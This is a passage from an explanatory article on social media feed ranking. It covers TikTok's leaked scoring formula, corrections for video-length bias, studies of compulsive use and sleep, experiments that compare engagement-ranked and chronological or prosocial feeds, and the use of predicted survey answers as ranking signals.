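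Such tests often fail, but the viewer can then just swipe to the next video, whereas on YouTube they have to go back to the list and choose again. Narayanan concludes that TikTok's advantage comes from this design and that its algorithm is standard. FlowingData's *TikTok algorithms work because of a lot of data* (2021) reports that Julian McAuley, a computer scientist who reviewed a leaked description of the system, also called it "traditional stuff" and credited the volume of data and the engaged users. If they are right, TikTok became better at optimizing for engagement without a breakthrough in prediction.

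The same design removes the need to choose each video. Narayanan notes that people will watch videos in a feed that they would never have clicked on, which favours material that appeals to their "basest impulses". Users can mark a video "Not interested", but the effect may not last. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When ‘For You’ Isn’t for You*, ran TikTok accounts they controlled and found that this was the most effective explicit signal, though TikTok hides it in the interface. Once the accounts stopped signalling disinterest in a topic, that topic again dominated many of their feeds.

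### TikTok's formula

In December 2021 The New York Times reported on a leaked document, "TikTok Algo 101", which engineers in Beijing had written for nontechnical colleagues. TikTok confirmed that it was authentic. Gizmodo reproduced the formula:

score = P_like × V_like + P_comment × V_comment + E_playtime × V_playtime + P_play × V_play

The formula is a weighted sum like Twitter's. *What Makes TikTok Tick* interprets each P as a predicted probability, E as the expected playing time and each V as a weight. The document called the formula "highly simplified" and did not disclose the weights.

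Playtime has an advantage in such a formula because every video shown produces some. Narayanan puts the usual ratio of likes to views on TikTok at about 5%. For a 5% chance of a like to add as much to the score as 12 seconds of expected playtime, TikTok would have to value a like 240 times as much as a second of playtime.

The document named more daily active users as the "ultimate goal". To reach it, TikTok optimized for retention and time spent, although retention does not appear in the formula. The document also suggested penalizing videos that ask for likes and, to prevent boredom, videos in categories the user had already watched that day.

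A retention metric gives a platform a reason to avoid boring or annoying its users, but it doesn't distinguish a person who opens the app every evening because they enjoy it from one who opens it despite having resolved not to.

### Reels and Shorts

Instagram launched Reels in August 2020, and YouTube began testing Shorts in India the following month. Both offer vertical videos in an endless feed, largely from accounts the viewer doesn't follow.

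Narayanan argued in December 2022 that Instagram's and YouTube's copies of TikTok worked less well because the older platforms had commitments to their existing creators. Instagram's stars had spent years building followers and would lose much of that advantage if Instagram ranked each video independently. Many early Shorts were also widescreen videos that YouTubers had cropped to fit.

Short videos accounted for 55% of the time users spent in TikTok's app, 37% in Instagram's and 26% in YouTube's, according to data from the analytics firm Sensor Tower that Tubefilter reported in January 2025. Baylor University's *Why TikTok Keeps You Scrolling* describes a survey in which users still rated TikTok above both imitators on effortlessness, accurate recommendations and pleasant surprises.

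### Correcting for a video's length

Ranking by watch time favours long videos, because even a bored viewer may watch 15 seconds of a one-minute video, which is longer than a single full play of a ten-second one. Engineers call this *duration bias*. *Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation* (Zhan, Pei and colleagues, 2022) showed that recommendations at Kuaishou, a Chinese rival of TikTok, shifted steadily towards longer videos over 11 months. Models trained on the resulting data can strengthen the bias.

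Zheng, Yi and colleagues (2022), in *DVR*, used records from the Chinese service WeChat Channels to measure how badly video length can mislead a recommender. Most of the models they trained to predict watch time selected videos with a total of 202 to 206 seconds of viewing. Always recommending the longest videos achieved 203 seconds, so the models had learned little beyond a preference for length. These models also selected almost as many videos that users had abandoned within two seconds as random selection did.

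Ranking by the percentage watched creates the opposite bias, toward short videos, because they are easier to finish. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, Narayanan suggests this may be why videos under 15 seconds remained dominant on TikTok after it allowed longer ones.

Zheng and colleagues instead compare each viewing with others of videos of similar length:

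watch time gain = (seconds watched − average for that length) / standard deviation for that length

Suppose people watch ten-second videos for 7 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 3, and one-minute videos for 25 seconds, with a standard deviation of 15.

| Video | Length | Seconds watched | Percentage watched | Watch time gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joke | 10 s | 10 | 100% | +1.0 |
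| Recipe | 60 s | 22 | 37% | −0.2 |
| Bicycle repair | 60 s | 50 | 83% | +1.7 |

Ranking by seconds watched puts the recipe video above the ten-second joke, although the recipe's viewer lost interest earlier than most. Ranking by percentage watched puts the joke first. Watch time gain, which compares watch time with the average for videos of similar length, puts the repair video first and the recipe last. But the joke can never score above 1.0, because a viewer who loved it and one who merely let it finish both watched for ten seconds. *Counteracting Duration Bias in Video Recommendation via Counterfactual Watch Time* (2024) tries to correct this by estimating how long a person would have kept watching if the video had been long enough.

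Zhan and colleagues' method for Kuaishou sorts videos into 30 groups by length and predicts how the watch time of a viewing will rank within its group, for example longer than 80% of the others. It then converts that rank into seconds. A long video still scores higher than a short one that interests the viewer equally, which suits a company that wants more viewing time.

A 24-hour test on 5% of Kuaishou's users, more than 15 million people, compared the method with a model that predicted seconds directly. The method raised watch time by 0.746%, while a typical improvement at Kuaishou adds about 0.1%. It did not significantly change likes, follows, shares or comments. An adapted version of YouTube's 2016 method raised watch time by 0.184% and likes by 1.0%. Kuaishou adopted the method that raised watch time more. The results include no survey of viewer satisfaction.

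### Use that people want to reduce

*Compulsive use* means use that people say they want to reduce but don't. The definition doesn't depend on time spent, so it includes someone who watches videos for 40 minutes a day and keeps failing to cut down, but not someone who happily watches for three hours. The term is not a diagnosis. DSM-5, the main American manual of mental disorders, recognizes gambling disorder but not social media addiction.

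Viewing records alone are a poor guide to who uses short-video feeds compulsively. *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025) analysed the TikTok histories of 107 people who had answered a survey. Those whose answers indicated that they were very likely addicted watched more and kept returning throughout the day, but models using only this kind of engagement data were poor at identifying them.

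Economists separate two parts of addiction. *Habit formation* means that using something today increases the desire to use it later. A *self-control problem* means that people use more than they would have chosen in advance. In *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song measured both in a 2020 experiment with about 2,000 American adults. An app on their Android phones recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

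To measure habit, the researchers offered a randomly chosen group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their app use over three weeks. The group's use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. It was still 19 minutes a day lower than the control group's in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes lower in the next three weeks.

To measure self-control, the researchers gave another random group a tool for setting daily limits on each app. The tool was optional, but 78% set limits that restricted their use and kept them to the end. Average use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. People were willing to give up an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks, which makes sense only if they expected to have trouble stopping without it.

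Allcott and colleagues combined these results in a model and estimated that self-control problems, amplified by habit, caused 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. The estimate depends on the model's assumptions, such as how quickly habits fade, and on a sample of volunteers recruited through Facebook and Instagram advertisements. The experiment did not track TikTok's app, and short video became much more popular afterwards.

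If the estimate is roughly right, time spent is a considerably inflated measure of what people want. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief that revisits the experiment, distinguishes features so entertaining that people would choose to allow themselves more time from features that make people want to restrict their use. Both kinds would increase time spent in an A/B test. Platforms can still be valuable to people who regret some of their use. The brief puts the annual loss from self-control problems at about $20 billion for American users, and cites estimates that individual platforms give them between $50 billion and more than $300 billion in value.

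### Time and sleep

*Impact of Short-Form Videos on Screentime and Sleep* (Agarwal and Ananthakrishnan, 2026) used detailed phone records from nearly 7,000 Americans who had installed TikTok to test whether short video only replaces time spent on other apps. Heavy users' total screen time rose by 221 minutes a week, even though they spent less time on games and other social media. Light users showed no effect.

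Heavy TikTok users went to bed about 12 minutes later each night and lost about 35 minutes of sleep a week, according to the Foster School of Business' *We've Long Suspected TikTok Was Stealing Our Sleep. Now There's Proof*. These users were roughly the top 10%, who spent more than 30 minutes a day on the app. The researchers inferred sleep from each day's longest period with the screen off. They found no such effect among heavy Netflix users.

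These people chose when to install TikTok, and the researchers classed them as heavy users based on how much they used it afterwards. Thirty minutes a day is already 210 minutes a week, so selecting the group this way tends to produce a large increase. Some people may also have installed the app because they had more free time.

Maarouf, Greene and colleagues (2025), in *Short-Form Video Platforms Drive Mobile Usage*, studied 1,764 Americans, comparing those who took up TikTok with those who took up Facebook and Instagram before these rivals had short-video feeds. Short video increased total phone use by up to 17%, but the effects were significant only in the daytime, whereas Agarwal and Ananthakrishnan found the largest increases late at night. The different comparison groups may explain part of the conflict, because new Facebook and Instagram users may also stay up later. Both studies support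 an increase in total phone use, but the effect on sleep is less certain.

Neither study separates the effect of the ranking from that of the format. An experiment on Douyin, TikTok's Chinese counterpart, did so by paying one group to switch off personalized recommendations for four weeks and another to stop using the app. According to *Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction* (2022), the group without personalization used Douyin significantly less afterwards and reported working or studying more efficiently. The group that had stopped using the app showed no significant change in later use. This suggests that personalization itself sustains some of the habit, though people may also have come to like the app less after four weeks of worse recommendations.

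### Mood and mental illness

Reducing the time people spend on apps is easier than improving their mood. In Allcott and colleagues' experiment, paying people to cut back raised an index of wellbeing by 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. The improvement came mainly from better concentration and less distraction. Happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety and depression did not change significantly.

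Deactivation studies, which pay people to switch off an account, have found effects of similar size. The 2026 brief reports that four weeks without Facebook improved wellbeing by 0.09 standard deviations in a 2020 study, and that five extra weeks without Facebook or Instagram improved it by about 0.05 in a 2025 study. The 0.09 improvement is roughly 25 to 40% of the effect of psychological interventions such as self-help and individual therapy. However, the group that gave up Douyin reported worse mental health.

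Non-randomized studies of short video disagree more widely. PsyPost's *Large meta-analysis links TikTok and Instagram Reels to poorer cognitive and mental health* covers a meta-analysis of 71 studies, with more than 98,000 participants in total, that associated heavier use with poorer attention and more anxiety, stress and depression. Brown (2025), a journalist at the libertarian magazine Reason, mocks a "tech panic world" in which people take such harm for granted. The association alone does not show that the videos cause these problems, since anxious people may watch more of them to distract themselves.

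*Digital gratification*, by contrast, found that people in rural China who took up frequent short-video use had lower depression scores at first, with smaller benefits later. The paper suggests that the videos provided meaningful leisure. The benefits were larger in poorer regions.

This evidence does not establish an effect on mental illness. The experiments measured symptoms with survey questions over a few weeks, so they cannot show whether years of use cause clinical depression or an anxiety disorder.

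### Average effects, heavy users and minors

Researchers who doubt that social media does much harm emphasize these small average effects. Because the studies used random assignment, the results can't be explained by unhappy people using social media more. If the apps were a major cause of distress, a month without them should arguably produce more than a few percentile points of improvement.

Others reply that an average can hide serious harm to a minority. If quitting improved the wellbeing of one person in ten by 0.9 standard deviations and did nothing for the rest, the average gain would be 0.09 standard deviations. The experiments partly support this. Self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of Allcott and colleagues' participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. Payments and limits also helped people more if they had scored higher on addiction at the start. But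 neither result shows that any group gained as much as 0.9 standard deviations.

Experiments on individuals can also miss social effects. A person who quits while their friends continue loses touch with them, which might not happen if they all quit together. The 2026 brief cites research in which users valued a platform when they considered it alone, but its overall value was negative once the researchers counted the harm to people who stay off it.

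The evidence is weakest for minors, who are at the centre of the public argument. Participants in Allcott and colleagues' experiment were 34 on average, and none were under 18. The effects were similar for those under 30. Children may form habits more easily and be less aware of them, though they may also benefit more from entertainment and contact with friends. Ebster, Lauerer and colleagues noted in *Taming the endless scroll* (June 2026) that nobody had previously synthesized the evidence on short video alone for people aged 25 and under.

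Campaigners rely more on tests of what the feed shows. *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?* (Dittmer, 2026) describes Amnesty International research in which a child's account could go from a few sad videos to a stream of depressive ones, some about suicidal thoughts, in less than an hour. TikTok disputes such findings, but the European Commission has preliminarily found that the company did too little about the risk. The tests show that a vulnerable child could encounter such a feed, but not how often this happens or how much it worsens the child's condition. A four-week experiment on adults cannot answer those questions either.

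### What time limits change

The main independent evidence that limits reduce use is an experiment by Allcott and colleagues, in which the effect declined only slightly over 12 weeks. People with access to limits also reported fewer signs of compulsive use, such as losing sleep or using their phone for longer than they intended. Their wellbeing rose by 0.04 standard deviations, too little to distinguish from chance.

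The limits built into most phones and apps are weaker than those in the experiment. There, surveys guided people through choosing a limit that matched the screen time they wanted, and most versions of the tool did not let them override it immediately. Apple's Screen Time and Google's Digital Wellbeing allow immediate overrides. TikTok offers session timers and screen limits but does not turn them on by default, according to the Foster School of Business. According to the 2026 brief, people rarely use built-in limits, partly because companies place them deep in settings menus.

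A limit that nobody can override is impractical for someone who urgently needs a message or a map. Allcott and colleagues therefore let some participants extend a limit only after waiting 2, 5 or 20 minutes. The idea is that temptation fades quickly, so people who have to wait for extra time will choose more as they would have in advance. The best length for the delay is still an open question. Such tools also depend on people recognizing that they need them, and the control group repeatedly underestimated its future use by about 6 minutes a day.

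## Experiments comparing engagement ranking with other feeds, 2018 to 2026

Platforms and academics have also run experiments that replace the feed's ranking, which time limits leave unchanged. The simplest alternative is a *chronological feed*, which shows the newest posts from followed accounts first and ignores predicted engagement. More recently, academics have written browser extensions that reorder people's feeds without the platform's help, so they can test rankings that no company offers.

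### Chronological feeds at Facebook, Instagram and Twitter

In 2018 Facebook gave some users a roughly chronological feed. After 10 days they were spending 3% less time on the site, and their time on the site was still falling when the test ended. Twitter began a much longer test in 2016, putting a holdout group of users on a chronological feed. The best-known experiment took place around the 2020 US election, when academics working with Meta moved some consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*). The table gives the changes relative to the normal ranking, as Cunningham and colleagues collected them.

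| Test | Use of the platform | Low-quality posts |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2018 | Time spent −3% | – |
| Facebook, 2020 | Time spent −20% | Untrustworthy share +70% |
| Instagram, 2020 | Time spent −10% | Untrustworthy share +20% |
| Twitter holdout, from 2016 | Posts seen per day −38% | Rate of "marginally abusive" posts +8% |

People used each of these chronological feeds less, so ranking does raise the metrics it is meant to raise. As the last column shows, the feeds without engagement ranking also contained more untrustworthy or abusive posts. This result is more surprising, because Facebook's own researchers had linked high engagement with low quality.

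The main reason is that the normal feeds also used quality signals. Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape our political views* points out that Meta's ranking demotes sources that repeatedly share misinformation. The chronological feed removed that demotion along with the engagement predictions. Suppose 5% of the posts from the accounts someone follows are untrustworthy. Ranking by engagement alone might raise that to 8%, and a demotion might then cut it to 4%. The chronological feed, at 5%, would look worse than the normal feed, even though the engagement predictions had increased the share of untrustworthy posts. Separating the two effects would require a third group with engagement ranking and no quality signals. Facebook's integrity holdout came closer, but it removed only some of the signals.

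A larger share of bad posts can also mean fewer of them in total. If Twitter's 8% refers to the share of posts seen, people in the holdout saw about a third fewer abusive posts than other users, because they saw far fewer posts overall. On Facebook, however, a 70% larger share would outweigh a 20% drop in use.

The chronological feed was better in other respects. It cut hateful and intolerant posts on Facebook almost in half, according to Platformer. Guess and colleagues found that it also showed people more posts from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences.

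### Emergency changes during the 2020 experiment

Facebook altered its normal ranking while the 2020 experiment was running. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that the company made 63 temporary changes to limit false claims of voter fraud, and that Guess and colleagues did not report them. Using a separate set of Facebook data, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% from 3 November, almost six weeks into the experiment.

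Guess and colleagues had found that the share of content from untrustworthy sources was 40.9% lower in the normal feed than in the chronological one. If the emergency changes caused the whole 24% fall and had applied throughout the experiment, the normal feed's share would have been about 22% lower without them. The true correction is probably smaller, because the fall began partway through the experiment. It is also uncertain, because the two teams defined untrustworthy sources differently and the exact dates of most changes are not public.

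The criticism therefore weakens the claim that Facebook's ordinary ranking protected people from misinformation, but it doesn't prove the opposite. It also shows that Facebook could reduce misinformation considerably when it chose to. The company later withdrew the changes, and some employees said it did so for the sake of growth.

### Political attitudes after a change of feed

Three months on a chronological feed did not significantly change people's political knowledge, their positions on issues or their *affective polarization*, which is how much more warmly they feel towards their own party than the other. A related experiment cut posts from like-minded sources by a third. Fortune (2023) reported that neither this change nor removing reshared posts significantly affected attitudes. In July 2026, members of the same research group published *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram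 in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026), which found that exposure to untrustworthy sources was concentrated and had no effect on attitudes.

One possible explanation is that three months is too short. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) offer another, that switching a ranking off doesn't undo its earlier effects. In the summer of 2023 they paid 4,965 American users of X to spend about seven weeks on either the algorithmic "For you" feed or the chronological "Following" feed, chosen at random. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the experiment could measure the effects of switching the algorithm on as well as off. The effects in the table are in standard deviations.

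| Outcome | Switching on | Switching off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| View that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Low wellbeing | +0.03 | +0.01 |

Only the first four effects of switching the algorithm on are statistically significant. For example, 41% of those who switched it on had a negative view of Ukraine's president, compared with 33% of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

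The likely mechanism is a change in whom people follow. The algorithmic feed contained 27% more posts from political activists and 58% fewer from news organizations, and people who switched to it began following more conservative activists. Even their chronological feeds then contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched. People who turn the algorithm off still follow the accounts it helped them find, so a chronological feed doesn't show what they would have chosen without ranking.

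However, people who had already chosen the chronological feed were slightly older and better educated than the other group, and may have differed in personality. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for the differences they could measure and got similar results. The shift came mainly from Republicans and independents. The result applies to X's ranking in 2023 and does not show that engagement ranking favours conservatives in general.

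### Rating the two feeds post by post

Milli and colleagues studied whether people wanted the posts that Twitter's ranking selected, which questions about general attitudes can't show. They asked users about individual tweets. Between 11 and 27 February 2023, 806 American users took part in a total of 1,730 sessions. In each session, a browser extension covered the page while it collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown the person. The researchers also retrieved the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed.

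Participants then rated the tweets from both feeds, mixed in random order. For each tweet, they judged the author's emotions, reported their own, and said whether they wanted to see similar tweets. If a tweet was political, they also judged its leaning and hostility, and said how it made them feel about each political side. The table shows how the ranked tweets differed from the chronological ones, in standard deviations.

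| What readers judged | Difference |
|---|---|
| Author's anger | +0.47 |
| Author's anxiety | +0.23 |
| Author's sadness | +0.22 |
| Reader's own anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's own anxiety | +0.12 |
| Reader's own happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's own sadness | +0.09 |
| Strength of political leaning | +0.24 |
| Author's hostility to political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's feeling about the other side | −0.17 |
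| Reader's feeling about their own side | +0.08 |
| Wanting to see such tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political only | −0.18 |

If ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 would mean that the average ranked tweet seemed angrier than about 68% of the chronological ones. Among political tweets alone, the difference in the author's anger was 0.75. Labels from the language model GPT-4 produced similar results, so the findings do not depend only on how readers with different political views interpret a tweet.

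Milli and colleagues registered their predictions in advance, including that the ranked tweets would leave readers happier and less angry. They expected this because platforms test whether their rankings bring people back. Readers instead felt more of every emotion the survey measured.

Ranking had a small effect on how much people wanted to see the tweets, compared with its effect on use. According to the holdout figures, ranking led Twitter's users to see about 60% more posts, but in this audit they rated the ranked tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher, and rated the ranked political tweets lower. Ranking could still have benefited users overall, because a larger number of slightly better posts may be worth more in total. For political posts, though, ranking by engagement favoured different tweets from the ones users said they preferred.

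Twitter's ranked feed also included tweets from accounts that users didn't follow, which the chronological feed left out, so some of the extra anger may have come from those tweets rather than from the order of posts. Participants were younger than the Twitter users in a national election survey, and 56% were Democrats, compared with 43% in that survey.

### A feed built from stated preferences

Milli and colleagues used the same ratings to simulate a third feed. They gave each tweet 1 point if the person wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not. They then built each person's feed from the ten highest-scoring of the roughly twenty tweets that person had rated, breaking ties at random.

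Tweets in this feed expressed less anger, sadness and anxiety, and more happiness, than those in Twitter's ranking. They were also less partisan and less hostile, mainly because the feed contained fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Readers did not feel significantly better about the other side than they did with Twitter's ranking. Ranking tweets by what people say they want may therefore make a feed more pleasant while showing them less disagreement.

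A small change to the formula reduced this problem. Many tweets tie because there are only three possible scores, so Milli and colleagues tried breaking ties in favour of tweets without hostility. The resulting feed had much less hostility and did not increase the share of tweets from the reader's own side. The tie-break replaced chance with a judgement about what is good for society, but only where the reader had expressed no preference between two tweets.

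Nobody browsed the simulated feed, so the simulation shows what such a feed would contain but not how it would affect users. It also drew on only about twenty tweets per person, around half of them already selected for engagement. A platform has a much larger pool, which might include civil posts from the other side that readers would welcome.

### Moving hostile posts up and down

Later experiments changed what people saw as they browsed. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes a ten-day experiment on X with 1,256 American users during the 2024 presidential campaign. A browser extension sent each person's "For You" feed to a language model, which checked political posts for eight kinds of content, including support for political violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. The model classed a post as hostile if it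 contained at least four of the eight. Hostile posts made up about 11% of the average feed.

After three days without changes, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed for one group, which then saw 91% fewer of them than its control group. For another group, it inserted hostile posts that matched the reader's politics, raising exposure by 23%. Participants rated their warmth towards the other party from 0 to 100 degrees.

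| Measure | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the other party, after the experiment | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| The same, in surveys inside the feed | +3.2 | −2.6 |
| Anger while browsing (0 to 100) | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness while browsing (0 to 100) | −3.7 | +4.4 |

A change of two degrees is about as much as American polarization has shifted in three years. The estimate is imprecise, ranging from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees for the group that saw fewer hostile posts, but it is more credible because the opposite treatment had the opposite effect. Most participants said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The differences in emotion had faded by the final survey. Beckwith notes in *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X’s feed can alter political attitudes*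 that it is unknown whether the change in warmth lasts.

A chronological feed changes many things at once, including the amount of political content, and some of those changes may cancel out. Moving only hostile posts is a narrower change, which may be why it affected polarization even though the switches between feeds at Meta and X did not.

Accounts differ on how the change affected engagement. The 2024 version found no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts. *Science* published the final version in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. According to ScienceBlog, people shown fewer hostile posts spent somewhat less time on X and liked fewer posts, but engaged at slightly higher rates with the posts they did see. A platform that judged the change by likes per post would therefore see an improvement, despite the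 drop in time spent.

### Five "prosocial" rankings over six months

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of alternatives for much longer in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. Their browser extension altered the feeds of desktop users of Facebook, X and Reddit from September 2024 to February 2025. They chose three of the five rankings through a competition among researchers. The sample of 9,386 people included 2,729 whose feeds the extension did not alter.

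| Ranking | What it did | Change in polarization (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Raised posts that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also lowered insults, attacks and moral outrage | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that contradict party stereotypes | Not significant |
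| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones a language model expected both parties' supporters to value | Not significant |
| Add News | Added posts from 95 credible news sources, up to 15% of the feed | −0.044 |

Taken together, the rankings reduced polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. They also narrowed the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other party by about 1.5 degrees, partly because people felt cooler towards their own. They had no significant effect on wellbeing, knowledge of the news, empathy with the other side or support for political violence. The team had registered ten main outcomes and found effects on three, so the small effect on polarization needs replication.

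The effects on use were also tiny, and they were mixed. People spent about 22 seconds less a day on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. If X's ranking had already maximized time spent, an outside change should not have increased it. Stray and colleagues conclude that a platform cannot assume that improving its feed will hurt its business. That is a fair reading of the X result, but the experiment did not cover phones, where most people use social media, and one ranking, Diverse Approval, reduced time on X.

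Users reported slightly worse experiences, by 0.038 standard deviations. Most of the decline came from Add News and Challenging Stereotypes, which both added posts from accounts people didn't follow and may have displaced posts they valued. Add News reduced polarization the most but also made people's experience worse. The stated-preference feed had a similarly mixed result, making tweets more pleasant without making readers feel better about the other side. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic came closest to avoiding such a trade-off, with less polarization and no significant decline in experience.

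An eight-week experiment on Bluesky, a smaller network similar to X, found less of a conflict. *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (2026) compared an engagement feed, a chronological feed and a new design called "diversified extremity", which reduces the influence of the most extreme users. After the election, users of the engagement feed saw 57.3% more political posts than users of the chronological feed, according to Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling*. The new design showed fewer toxic and moralizing posts than the engagement feed, and did so without harming users' overall experience, according to Northwestern University's *Researchers found that diversifying social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026).

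That design is meant to give people an accurate idea of what others think. *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* describes four studies on a simulated network with 7,295 participants. Engagement ranking led people to overestimate how often others post moral and emotional political content. A bridging algorithm, which favours posts that appeal across political divides, led them to underestimate how often others post some of that content.

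### If everyone's feed changed

Like holdouts, these experiments do not measure how creators would adapt if everyone's ranking changed. If engagement ranking has made tweets angrier in general, Milli and colleagues' audit understates its effect, because both feeds it compared would contain the angrier tweets.

There is some evidence that changing the feed for everyone would have a larger effect. In the six-week experiment that hid toxic posts on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues also found that participants' own posts became less toxic, so their friends would see fewer toxic posts too. Stray and colleagues expect similar effects from their rankings, and expect journalists and politicians to adapt to whatever a new ranking favours.

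A new ranking could also become less effective as people adapt to it. During these experiments nobody had a reason to write posts to exploit the language models, because the models ranked only a few thousand feeds. If X ranked every feed by signs of compassion and curiosity, people who wanted an audience would learn to display those signs, as publishers learned to write headlines that drew clicks. Six months of testing on volunteers cannot show how much of the benefit would remain after people adapted.

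## Predicted survey answers as a ranking target, from 2019

Unlike the outside researchers who reordered people's feeds, a platform can ask users what they think of a post and build their answers into its own ranking. Facebook began doing this in May 2019, favouring links that it predicted people would call worth their time, and YouTube's valued watch time relies on the same method. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe were already using such surveys.

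A survey answer can provide information that a like does not. Someone who likes a photograph of a singer at the Grammys may care about the singer or only about the dress, and the platform can find out by asking. But it can ask about only a tiny share of what people see, so it has to predict nearly all the answers it uses to rank a feed.

### From a few answers to a score for every video

Yu, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *USM*, explain how TikTok makes these predictions. The app places surveys among the videos in some people's feeds. One asks whether they liked a video they have just watched. Another asks whether the video is suitable for TikTok, and anyone who answers "no" or "only for 18+" gets a second page asking why.

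Engineers train a neural network on the answers. Its inputs describe the user, the video and the video's author, and its outputs are the chances that this user would give each answer. The network can then make the same estimate for videos that TikTok has never asked anyone about. The ranking system adds these estimates to the value function:

score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ + score from likes, follows and other actions

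Each s is the predicted probability of one survey answer, and the matching w is its weight. TikTok's network predicts complaints such as "I don't like it", so their weights would have to be negative to push disliked videos down.

### Who answers, and what the question asks

Few users answer the surveys. Kuaishou shows its questionnaire on about 0.5% of video views and gets a response to fewer than 2% of those, so it has an answer for less than one view in 10,000. At TikTok, the same person rarely rates several videos, so the engineers could not directly test whether their model ordered videos correctly for an individual. They checked it against reports and dislikes instead.

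Users who answer surveys may also differ from those who don't. TikTok trained a second network to estimate each user's chance of answering, and weights every answer by one divided by that chance. Suppose Ana answers half of her surveys and Ben answers one in 50. After 100 surveys each, Ana has given 50 answers with a weight of 2 each, and Ben has given 2 answers with a weight of 50 each, so both users have a total weight of 100.

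Among the quarter of users least likely to respond, this correction raised the satisfaction model's accuracy at separating the two kinds of answer from 0.71 to 0.855, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In a live test, it cut by 3.53% the share of survey answers that called a video inappropriate. The method still assumes that Ben's two answers represent the 98 he didn't give. Yu and colleagues also acknowledge that some people may answer at random.

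The wording of the question matters too. Workshop participants had found significant differences between asking whether a post makes you angry and asking whether it would make people angry. They also found it hard to get answers other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. A mildly amusing video and an unforgettable one can both be "worth your time". One YouTube survey addressed this by offering mostly positive answers, from "not good" and "good" up to "absolutely outstanding".

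A company can also choose a survey question because of the results it produces. According to former employees, Facebook picked "good for the world" because the answers correlated with its other measures of misinformation. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a platform can test questions until it finds an innocuous one that justifies a more controversial demotion.

Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey model that takes the main ranking system's own predictions, such as the chance of a like, as inputs. If people tend to give poor ratings to videos with a long expected watch time and a low chance of a like, the model can learn to lower the scores of videos with that combination. In effect, the survey answers then adjust the weights on the engagement predictions. But if two videos have the same inputs and people regret watching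 only one of them, the model will still give both the same score.

### What a correlation of 0.2 buys

One platform at the workshop reported that its predictions typically correlated at about 0.2 with people's actual survey answers, where 0 is useless and 1 is perfect, though it could do better in certain cases.

Suppose a person would call half of 1,000 posts worth their time, and the model sorts the posts into a better half and a worse half. If its sorting has a correlation of 0.2 with the person's judgments, the better half contains 300 worthwhile posts and the worse half 200. A feed drawn only from the better half would be 60% worthwhile instead of 50%.

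The platform gains more when it has more posts to choose from. The table shows how many standard deviations above the average rating the post with the highest prediction would be rated, if predictions and ratings both follow bell curves.

| Posts to choose from | Correlation 0.2 | Perfect prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 2.51 |

Of ten posts, the one with the best predicted survey answer would rank at about the 62nd percentile of what the person might have seen. That improvement over random choice is worthwhile for a system that serves billions of posts, but it is less than half of the possible gain. A feed that already ranks by engagement has some of this improvement, so a survey model built from the same engagement predictions would add less.

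However, a single survey answer is a noisy record of what someone thinks. If people would answer differently when asked twice, even an excellent model's predictions could not reach a correlation of 1 with their answers.

### Facebook's questions, 2019 to 2022

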